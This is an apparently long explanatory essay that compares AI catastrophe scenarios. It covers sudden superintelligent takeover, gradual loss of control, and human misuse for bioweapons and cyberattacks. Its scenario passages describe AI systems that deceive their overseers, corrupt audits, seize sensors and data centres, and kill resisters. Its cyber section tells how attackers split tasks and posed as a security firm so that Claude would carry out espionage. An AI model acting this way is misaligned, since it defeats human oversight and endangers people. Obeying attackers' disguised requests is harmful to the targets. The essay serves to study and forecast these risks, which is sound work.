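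Yudkowsky also did not expect any sign that would persuade everyone that AGI was close. A fire alarm works because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving, but achievements in AI are easier to dismiss. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned mainly that a machine could play chess well without general intelligence. Yudkowsky predicted that some researchers would believe AGI was imminent only when an AI seemed smart in conversation. That sign was still ambiguous to one later reader, who found ChatGPT smart in conversation and asked in a comment under *There's No Fire Alarm* whether it was therefore already an AGI.

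His historical examples give some reason to distrust confident dates, though all of them are inventions that came sooner than expected. He concedes that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was decades away. The examples still don't rule out giving probabilities. Another commenter compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears, but the chance on each roll is known to be 5%.

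Yudkowsky is more willing to estimate what would happen after the first dangerous system appears. *AGI Ruin* predicts that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. A careful leader would therefore have little time to stop the rest. To illustrate the power needed, he describes an AI that could destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, although he says he does not advocate doing this.

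### What would come first

If this view is right, lesser AI disasters might never have time to happen. Ordinary accidents like those in Bostrom's story could still occur, but people would learn the wrong lesson from them. A failed takeover would be a much better warning, but an AI that could plan well would not attempt one until it expected to win. *AGI Ruin* also argues that some dangerous behaviour may first appear when a system can defeat its creators, so developers would have no earlier examples to study.

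On this view, a catastrophe with many survivors is also unlikely. Yudkowsky thinks that losing a conflict with such a system would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. A forecaster who agreed with him would consider AI-caused extinction nearly as likely as an AI catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for AI catastrophe, which suggests they thought most of the risk came from other scenarios.

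The view is hard to test because it doesn't predict smaller disasters beforehand. The clearest evidence against this part of the view would be AI systems that tried to deceive their developers or seize power while still too weak to succeed.

### Objections made before 2025

An AI that exists only on computers has no obvious way to overpower anyone. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which reconstructs the book's central argument, includes the premise that an early superintelligence would have the physical means to control any resource on Earth. *AGI Ruin* suggests how it might get them. In its scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins. The proteins form a microscopic factory, which builds machines that spread through the air, enter people's bodies and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky presents this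 as a lower bound on what such a system could do.

Critics doubted that intelligence alone could produce new technology so quickly. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production. New weapons require precise manufacturing and repeated experiments, and an AI could not replace all of these with simulations. The AI's weapon would also have to work on the first try, since one that only half worked would alert its victims.

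Yudkowsky points out that critics used to question whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that he has heard this less since DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold learned from decades of laboratory measurements, and predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a self-replicating machine that works the first time. The objection is a stronger reason to think a takeover would be slow than to think it would fail. An AI that needed years to build its weapons could still win, though it would have to avoid detection the whole time.

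Another objection is that several powerful systems would arrive together and keep each other in check. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky from 2008, expected AI projects to share or copy each other's advances, as firms in other industries do, so that none would get far ahead. Yudkowsky later replied in *AGI Ruin* that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. For example, an AI that wants paperclips might be told to check the designs of one that wants staples, and the two could agree to split the universe instead of exposing each other.

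That agreement requires each AI to verify the other's commitment, which Yudkowsky says human-level systems could not do. So rival AIs might still expose each other's plans before they became superintelligent. How much protection this gives depends on how long that period lasts and on whether the rivals are separate, since many copies of one model, as in Cotra's account, could all have the same unwanted goal.

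Other critics expected progress to be continuous. One reader of *There's No Fire Alarm* complained that Yudkowsky and his colleagues assumed a fast takeoff, when AI had so far overtaken humans only on narrow tasks and after much work. Another replied that human brains had not evolved to do nuclear engineering or computer science, yet people learned both. This suggests that a general ability to learn exists, and that a system that acquired it would gain many skills at once.

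A third reader suggested how smooth progress could end in a jump. If general intelligence requires three abilities and developers master them one at a time, the first two will probably be far beyond human level by the time the last reaches it. Each ability would improve gradually, but the complete system would be superhuman in most respects as soon as it existed.

A single system might also win without a sudden jump in capabilities. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a slower scenario in which one project uses its AI for research, buys more computing hardware, and gradually pulls far enough ahead to defeat all opposition. Continuous progress would weaken the case for a sudden takeover, but it would not entirely remove the first-try problem. Even if capabilities rise smoothly, there must be a first time that an AI could win, and earlier tests can only approximate that situation.

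### The case restated in 2025

In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimates for this scenario. The survey report suggested that some may have done so only because they had come to expect another catastrophe first, so a lower estimate did not necessarily mean that a respondent had rejected the argument for the scenario.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the argument for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main claim is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die, whichever company or country builds it. They argue that companies "grow" AI systems through training and so can't choose the goals those systems end up with. To illustrate what could happen, they tell a story about an AI called Sable that escapes its developers' control. They still think the outcome is much easier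 to predict than the date or the exact route. They call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI.

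## The view that control would be lost gradually

Christiano shared Yudkowsky's worry about misaligned systems, but he expected people to hand control to them over a period of years. By 2021 researchers had described at least five such scenarios. *What failure looks like* describes two, one in which systems pursue easily measured goals and another in which they seek influence for themselves. Christiano later wrote a more detailed story about systems that keep everything looking good until they seize the cameras. Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI, described a "Production Web" of automated companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a single project could defeat all the others even if AI never made a sudden jump.

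| Scenario | What the systems optimise | How people lose control | Point of no return | Do people die? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano, part one | Easily measured goals, such as fewer reported crimes | Human reasoning can no longer compete with the machines' | None that anyone could identify | Not necessarily |
| Christiano, part two | Influence, as a means to other goals | Automated systems fail together during a crisis | The first crisis from which people can't recover | Probably many |
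| Christiano's later story | Good results on every camera and record | Systems seize the sensors and data centres | Late, once the systems can defeat all monitoring | Everyone dies or loses all power |
| Critch's Production Web | Production | Automated companies become too powerful and too useful to stop | Before people agree that there is a danger | Everyone |
| Kokotajlo's slow takeoff | Whatever goals the leading system has | One project pulls ahead of its rivals | When the project gains a decisive strategic advantage | Depends on the system's goals |

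### How systems come to control the reports

Christiano argues that machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, and so helps people pursue the goals they can measure more than the other goals they care about. For example, a political campaign can try many messages on a voter and see which ones win his vote, but it can't use trial and error to find out whether his vote will help create the society he wants.

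Crime statistics are an example of how the gap could lead to a loss of control. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 60% of them, so the police record 600. The city trains an AI system to reduce the recorded number. One policy prevents 100 burglaries, which lowers the recorded number to 540. A second policy prevents none but makes reporting so tedious that only 40% of burglaries are reported, which lowers the recorded number to 400. Training on the recorded number favours the second policy. Christiano expected automated law enforcement to eventually hide its failures, suppress complaints and intimidate citizens.

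People would notice some of this and improve the measures. In Christiano's later story, an automated factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. Developers respond by penalising systems heavily whenever somebody later corrects an audit. This works for a while, because systems avoid fraud that people would later discover. But a system can also avoid the penalty by preventing anyone from correcting the audit. Each further repair relies on another check, and eventually the systems are capable enough to corrupt that one too.

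For years the repairs in this story appear to succeed. People audit the auditors, hundreds of cameras monitor every link in the chain, and life gets better by every available measure. But machines build and maintain the cameras, and eventually no human can tell whether a factory makes household goods or weapons without asking another AI, whose training rewards it for reporting no trouble. The systems then break into the sensors, seize the data centres and make the records show only good news from then on. They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano did not offer this as his main forecast. He wrote that, compared with what he expected, alignment was harder in the story, society handled AI more competently, and the outcome was worse.

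The first part of *What failure looks like* describes a quieter outcome. People do get richer for a while, and educated observers disagree about whether anything is wrong because the machines' growing influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Populist movements demand reform without knowing what to reform. Any state that halts the process falls behind economically and militarily.

DeepMind's *Threat Model Literature Review* found this mechanism believable because something similar already happens in science and on social media. The researchers were less convinced that people would be unable to stop it. If no system actively resists, people might be able to keep correcting the measures indefinitely, especially with AI to help them think. The researchers also questioned whether the result would be much worse than a society run for the benefit of shareholders or corrupt officials.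 Christiano's later comments suggest that he had assumed some systems would resist, but many readers understood the scenario without that assumption.

### Systems that wait for a crisis

The second part of *What failure looks like* focuses on AI systems that resist human control. It argues that training keeps whatever systems score well, and that a system that seeks influence will score well because pleasing its trainers is the best way to gain more. Rewarding systems that seem honest doesn't help much, since an influence-seeking system will then try to seem honest.

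It is uncertain how often training would produce such systems. Christiano worried because many different goals would give a system a motive to seek influence, and far fewer match what its developers intend. But training changes a system gradually, so he hoped it might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to gain anything from scheming. On balance, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking systems would appear unless developers took special measures.

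At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful. Occasionally a system fails, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, but by then society depends too heavily on automation to give it up. Then a crisis such as a war causes some systems to fail, which disrupts others, and the influence-seekers no longer gain by behaving well. Christiano also thought control could be lost without bloodshed, with military leaders issuing an order one day and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

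One reader doubted that the systems would defect together, because those with the most influence would have the most to lose from a collapse and might police one another. The reader compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once, which would be disastrous but is very unlikely. Another reader replied that something like this had happened in China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. That example suggests that a wave of defections doesn't need a central plan, but the scenario also requires AI systems to expect to do better after a collapse than before it, which the example doesn't show.

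A Vox article about Christiano's essay gave some readers the impression that his scenario involved no violent takeover. Christiano replied that control of the military was a central example of the influence he had in mind. He did not think the AI systems would need an army capable of defeating a united humanity, because humanity would probably lose control in some easier way first. The essay describes what he thought failure would look like, but he said his median outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

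### Competition without a villain

In Critch's Production Web, companies adopt software that automates management, and companies without it lose business. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with each other in materials, construction and energy. Within a few years they have replaced nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Prices fall so far that nobody can convince a court that the companies are harming consumers. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the companies are too well defended to stop, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

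Critch retold the story with different details to show how little they matter. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves, whereas in the original the companies abandon them for digital currencies. Every version ends the same way because companies are competing to produce more, which rewards whichever one takes the next step. Critch compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, so persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member. He thought that fixing a single AI system or shutting down a single company might likewise achieve nothing unless the competitive pressure also fell.

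Many readers thought the story still depended on misalignment. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as automated and productive as its rivals, and its shareholders would not want to run out of oxygen. According to the *Threat Model Literature Review*, commenters believed the danger would no longer be existential if developers could align each system with its user. Critch answered that the central problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, so people would have to solve both the technical problem and the cooperation problem.

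Kokotajlo's scenario also begins with many AI systems spread across the economy, but ends with one winner. He supposed that takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. A technological lead of 30 years at the historical pace would then be equivalent to one of about four months to three years. Kokotajlo argued that states had won decisive advantages with leads of this relative size, and that an AI project might get such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret.

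A general acceleration, however, would help the followers too. If spying, copying and the movement of staff also became 100 times faster, a four-month lead would be as hard to keep as a 30-year lead is today. A few months after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo realised that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, and he eventually published a corrected version. A project's chance of pulling away depends on whether AI speeds up research more than it speeds up the spread of research. It plausibly would, because the spread depends partly on human institutions.

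It is also unclear how big a lead one project would need to take control. A project that fought the whole world would seem to need a large share of the world's economy or computing power. But Hitler had almost no resources in 1920, and twenty years later he controlled much of Europe. People who find this example more convincing will think a slow takeoff could easily end with a single ruler.

### What each kind of scenario has to assume

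A sudden takeover requires an AI that can defeat everyone despite starting with almost no resources. Humans only have to build the system and either release it or let it escape, because the takeover then happens too quickly to depend on any further human mistakes.

Slow scenarios require less capable AI systems, because people have already given the systems factories, money and perhaps drones. In the first part of *What failure looks like*, the systems never have to seize power. But people have years to notice the problem, so a slow scenario needs a reason for them to keep deploying the systems anyway. The usual reasons are profit, fear of rivals, lobbying by companies that benefit, and uncertainty about whether anything is wrong.

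These explanations must account for more in some scenarios than in others. Christiano's first scenario has few visible accidents, so ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to explain why nobody intervenes. In the Production Web, people see that they are losing control and carry on anyway, which requires much stronger pressure. The influence-seekers would probably cause violent incidents before taking control, and only great pressure or great negligence would explain why nobody acted on those incidents.

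There are precedents for both restraint and inaction. No state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even when they might have given it a temporary advantage. But scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and largely agreed about global warming in the 1980s, and emissions have continued. AI would be like nuclear weapons if the harm came quickly and everyone could see who had caused it, and like fossil fuels if the profits came years before the damage and other people suffered most of it. The slow scenarios mostly assume the second pattern, which is one reason someone who trusts governments to respond to danger might find a sudden takeover more plausible than a gradual one.

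### Why the catastrophe has no clear date

Forecasters who agreed on every detail of a slow scenario could still give different dates for the catastrophe, depending on which event they counted. In a hypothetical Production Web, companies automate their management in 2035, and auditors stop understanding the accounts in 2040. A government tries to shut the companies down in 2045 and fails. In 2060 the water runs out and billions of people die.

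If a catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity, the catastrophe in this sequence happens in the 2060s. An existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so it happens by 2045 and perhaps by 2040. It might even happen in 2035, if competition would prevent any later change of course. A forecaster certain of the whole sequence would therefore put the chance of mass deaths by 2050 near 0% and the chance of an existential catastrophe by then near 100%.

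Christiano's first scenario may never involve mass deaths. The 2022 tournament defined an AI catastrophe by the number of people killed, so someone who expected people to lose control but survive could have given such a catastrophe a very low probability while being extremely worried about AI.

The systems' goals also affect when control is lost. A system that must keep its human overseers satisfied needs great skill before it can take over the sensors unnoticed, so the point of no return comes late. A company that only maximises production can ignore people as soon as they cannot shut it down. Systems that seek influence might act earlier still, because they only need to hold on to power after a crisis they may not have caused.

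Christiano attached little importance to the exact timing. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, he guessed that a robot takeover might come about a year after the loss of control. He added that if machines had built a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, by 2050, it was not clear that anyone would care what had happened in 2048 and 2049. He was most interested in the last period when people could still change the outcome, which he thought would end before anything visibly terrible happened.

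He didn't set a sharp threshold for the severity of the outcome either. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said he often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost. He guessed that a failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This kind of figure combines probability with severity, so a 15% chance of losing everything and a certainty of losing 15% give the same result, although only the first sounds like a forecast of doom.

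### DeepMind's search for a shared story

In November 2022, members of DeepMind's safety team tried to find out how much researchers disagreed. In *Clarifying AI X-risk*, they reviewed the published scenarios and sorted them by technical cause and by the route to catastrophe. The technical causes were bad feedback during training and goals that nobody intended. Catastrophe could come either from a system that seeks power or from complicated interactions between many systems that people can't easily switch off.

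The team then supposed that misaligned AI had caused an existential catastrophe and asked how it had most likely happened. In their shared answer, developers scale up models like those of 2022 and train them further on human feedback, without needing many more fundamental innovations. Bad feedback and unintended goals both contribute, but unintended goals matter somewhat more. A system that can plan ahead seeks power and hides this from its developers, who don't understand its internal workings well enough to catch it. Important people fail to grasp the problem even after warning shots.

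This story is closest to Cotra's account of a model called Alex, which behaves well until human control weakens. As in the slow scenarios, people fail to respond adequately to warnings, but here a deceptive, power-seeking system causes the disaster. DeepMind's researchers concluded that people who worked on alignment might agree more than their arguments suggested. Those people still disagreed about how hard alignment was and what would count as a solution, and members of the DeepMind team differed on some parts of the story. Because the team had assumed a catastrophe from the start, people could agree on the story without agreeing on how likely it was.

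The team had also concentrated from the start on popular scenarios with a technical cause, leaving out those driven mainly by poor human decisions about how to use AI. They admitted that they had done little analysis of interactions between many systems. Their choice of a power-seeking system is therefore weak evidence against the Production Web.

One critic was surprised that the team had not chosen the scenario about measured goals. The critic argued that human feedback already rewards answers that fool the people giving it, so a disaster could happen without any system planning to seize power. This story should be more likely, the critic thought, because it needs fewer assumptions. A member of the team, speaking personally, replied that if misalignment did cause a catastrophe, the odds were about 20 to 1 that it would involve explicit deception. They disagreed partly about what counts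 as deception. The critic expected AI to mislead people much as people often mislead each other, through habits that make them look good and without a plan to deceive, so developers who searched a system's reasoning for such a plan might find nothing.

### Losing control without a takeover

After 2022 some authors moved further away from the idea that a single system would be to blame. In *TASRA* (2023), Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell classified large-scale risks by who would be accountable for them. Their six types are harm for which nobody in particular is responsible, AI whose effects are larger than its makers expected, AI that turns out worse than its makers expected, harm that companies knowingly tolerate for profit or influence, attacks by criminals, and use by states. The Production Web belongs to the first type because many companies contribute to the outcome and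 none of them chooses it.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative one builds up from lesser harms, including manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption. These harms gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

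Her distinction complicates the idea that near-term harms and existential risks are separate subjects. It also makes forecasting harder, because someone who studied only the final shock might blame a cyberattack or a financial crisis for a disaster that AI had made possible over twenty years. But societies adapt to repeated harms, so a long list of problems doesn't by itself show that they will accumulate. The accumulative view is right only if damage builds up faster than people can repair it.

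*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and co-authors published in January 2025, explains how people might lose control and be unable to regain it, even if no AI system seizes or seeks power. They argue that institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If AI fills these roles better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them. The changes could also reinforce each other. For example, a company that earns more by replacing its staff can spend the money lobbying for laws that favour further automation.

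States that rely on oil revenue offer a partial comparison. Because their governments depend less on taxing citizens, many are less accountable to them. But even these governments need people to run the oil industry, the police and the army. A fully automated state would not, so a population that had lost its influence might have no way to regain it.

The main objection, which readers had already made to the Production Web, is that people who lose their jobs could still vote and own shares, and that their AI systems, if loyal, would warn them and act for them. Defenders of the argument can reply that votes and property rights last only as long as states enforce them, and that loyal systems might lose out to less loyal ones. This reply is strong if loyal systems are much slower or more expensive than others, because competition will then tend to eliminate them. If there is almost no difference,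 owners can keep up with their rivals without giving up control.

Another objection is that most people might lose power to other people rather than to AI. A few owners or officials with obedient AI systems could govern without needing anyone else's labour or consent. Humans would still be in control, and better alignment would strengthen the rulers' position. People who thought this more likely than a gradual shift to rule by machines would worry more about who instructs AI than about whether it obeys.

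## The view that people would misuse AI first

An AI that follows its instructions perfectly can still cause a catastrophe if the person giving them wants one. People who expected misuse to come first argued that it would become possible before an AI could take over the world by itself, because it requires less of the AI. To take over, an AI would need its own goals and the ability to plan, act without help and overcome everyone who resists. A person who wants to kill on a large scale already has the goal, as well as hands, money and a legal identity. The AI only has to supply what the person lacks, which may be no more than specialist knowledge.

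In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a United States Senate subcommittee that AI risks fell into three groups by when they would arrive (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, already existed or soon would. Medium-term risks were two to three years away, and were chiefly that people would use AI to cause large-scale destruction, particularly with biology. He gave no date for long-term risks, which included a threat to humanity as a whole from autonomous systems. He thought these were at least potentially real, but most AI systems in 2023 only talked with their users.

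The biological forecast came from six months of work with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and the experts found that the AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, without safeguards, systems two to three years later would fill in all of them. He described the research only in outline, so outsiders could not check it from his testimony.

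Amodei's estimates of the pace of progress allowed a wide range of outcomes. He estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates gives systems about 30 times as powerful after two years at the slow end, and 8,000 times as powerful after three years at the fast end. He did not explain how much more power an AI would need to fill in the missing steps, so his date was a judgement rather than a result of the arithmetic.

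He also forecast only that many more people would have the technical ability to carry out an attack, not that one would happen. A misuse catastrophe may not come first even if misuse becomes possible first. Suppose that misuse has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year from 2026, and that a takeover becomes possible in 2036 and then has a 20% chance each year. The chance of a misuse catastrophe before 2036 is only about 10%, so the takeover would probably still come first. To expect misuse first, a person must also think that somebody is likely to use the new abilities, or that there will be a long gap before an AI could take over. The researchers in the 2020 survey do not seem to have generally thought this, since their median probability for misuse was about the same as for each of the other four named scenarios.

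### Motive, skill and materials

Biological attacks are very rare. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, found 36 in a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years, or about one in 5,800. Together, the 36 attacks killed about nine people, and at least half killed nobody. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the rarity of such attacks to how few people want to commit one and how rarely those people have the expertise and resources to do it.

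AI could make it more common for the same person to have both the skill and the motive to commit a mass killing. Suppose that one person in a million (8,000 people worldwide) would commit one if it were easy, and that one person in 100,000 has the skill. If skill and motive are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.08. If AI raises the share with the skill to one in 1,000, the expected number is eight. Amodei made the same argument without numbers in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he worried that AI would provide intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people.

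The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive for a biological attack, but according to Mouton and colleagues, its attempt to use botulinum toxin failed because it did not understand the bacterium that makes the toxin. In 1995 it killed 13 people in Tokyo with a chemical weapon, the nerve gas sarin. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several specialists in biological risk mention the cult when they explain their concern about AI. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Cambridge revealed that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools in combat operations and to design explosive devices.

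Sceptics reply that information was never the main obstacle. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that AI helps with research and planning, but points out that an attacker also needs facilities, materials and laboratory skills that people learn mostly by practice. Every step must work, so a plan with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, would succeed less than 1% of the time. Olvera concludes that AI help with a few steps would leave the odds extremely low.

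The same arithmetic is less reassuring for a society that faces many attackers. If AI raised the chance of success on three of the seven steps to 90%, the plan would succeed about 4.6% of the time, nearly six times as often as before. Among a hundred attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from about one to nearly five. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ends the attempt, but a patient attacker could try the step again.

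AI can also help defenders develop vaccines and recognise dangerous organisms. In late 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research with AI and prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts its funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. But defence can cost far more than attack. Mouton and colleagues cite estimates that a university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, while a complex vaccine against it could cost over $1 billion to develop. AI would have to help defenders much more than attackers to close that gap.

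### The trials of 2024

The first trials tested whether AI made people better at planning an attack. Mouton and colleagues, at the American research institute RAND, formed 12 teams of three researchers, and each team played attackers in one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had an AI model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Experts in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

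The teams with AI averaged 3.30 and the teams without it averaged 3.52. If AI had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 64% of the time. None of the plans was good enough to carry out. One of the two models refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users mostly went back to searching the internet.

Results from three extra teams suggest that the choice of people mattered more than the AI. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and they came last and third from last despite having a model. The third team, which was skilled at getting round a model's safeguards, came first, but fewer experts scored its plan, and they skipped a discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. That team's strength in biology came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers.

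OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and half of them students. OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use its GPT-4 model as well as the internet, and gave the biologists among them a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, participants with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points among biologists and 0.25 among students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

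Neither trial could rule out a worrying effect, because RAND compared just eight teams with four, and OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024) argued that the findings should shape future research but not be treated as conclusive. The trials also did not test the sceptics' main point, because participants wrote plans and answers but never had to make anything work in a laboratory.

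### Better scores than virologists

By the following year, AI models had begun to beat specialists on written questions about practical laboratory problems. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and its partners wrote the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks what has probably gone wrong in an experiment and draws on knowledge that virologists often pass on only in person. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own areas. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argued that models could already guide a motivated user in developing a biological weapon, almost the opposite of Mouton and colleagues' conclusion a year earlier.

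A model that can answer a question correctly may still be unable to help a novice answer it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the newest models score 55% to 61% on the test by themselves, but biology novices who took it with AI help scored only 28%. The novices may have had older models, asked poor questions or failed to recognise good answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 attempt to turn such scores into a probability. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the test. If these yearly rates held for a decade,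 the total risk would be about 3% and 14% respectively.

The experts thought safeguards would remove most of the extra risk. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. Their estimate fell back to 0.4% if developers also blocked jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

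Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, yet o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast meant that the risk had already risen to 1.5%. But they were asked about an epidemic with a death toll of 100,000, which is one eight-thousandth of the 800 million deaths that define a catastrophe here. The experts could therefore have thought such an epidemic fairly likely and a catastrophic one almost impossible.

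### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help novices with the practical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

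Three of the five tasks formed the core of the process. Four participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Other results slightly favoured AI. For example, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without it, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

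So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The results still make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. They don't show how much AI helped people who already had some training and could spot a wrong answer.

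The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But participants also had to work alone in four-hour sessions and could not study at home, while a real attacker could take months, recruit helpers and switch to better models as they came out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

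How long the result stays relevant depends on why the novices failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. If hands-on skill were the only obstacle, better chatbots might not change much. But SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may make fewer of those mistakes.

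The outcome surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group in the wet lab study would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
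| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Specialists underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, and then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they knew the result and 0.2% afterwards. The first figure is surprisingly low, because AI had already matched the virologists by then, and the experts in the earlier survey had expected a risk of 1.5% if that happened. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, but the gap suggests that people may change their forecasts less when something happens than they predict when asked to imagine it.

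In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to make biological weapons. They had not shown that the models would do so, and a company can reach such a threshold simply because its tests are not good enough to exclude the possibility. The Irish Times reports that by September 2026 the three companies also vetted users who wanted access to their most advanced capabilities. The policy lead at the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that a large biological attack was possible within a year.

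### Cyberattacks

Most of the obstacles that sceptics raise don't apply to computer crime. An attacker needs no laboratory or rare materials, can retry a failed step in seconds, and can let the AI carry out the attack.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers chose the targets, broke the work into small, innocent-looking tasks, and told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was working for a security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. The attackers succeeded against a few of the targets.

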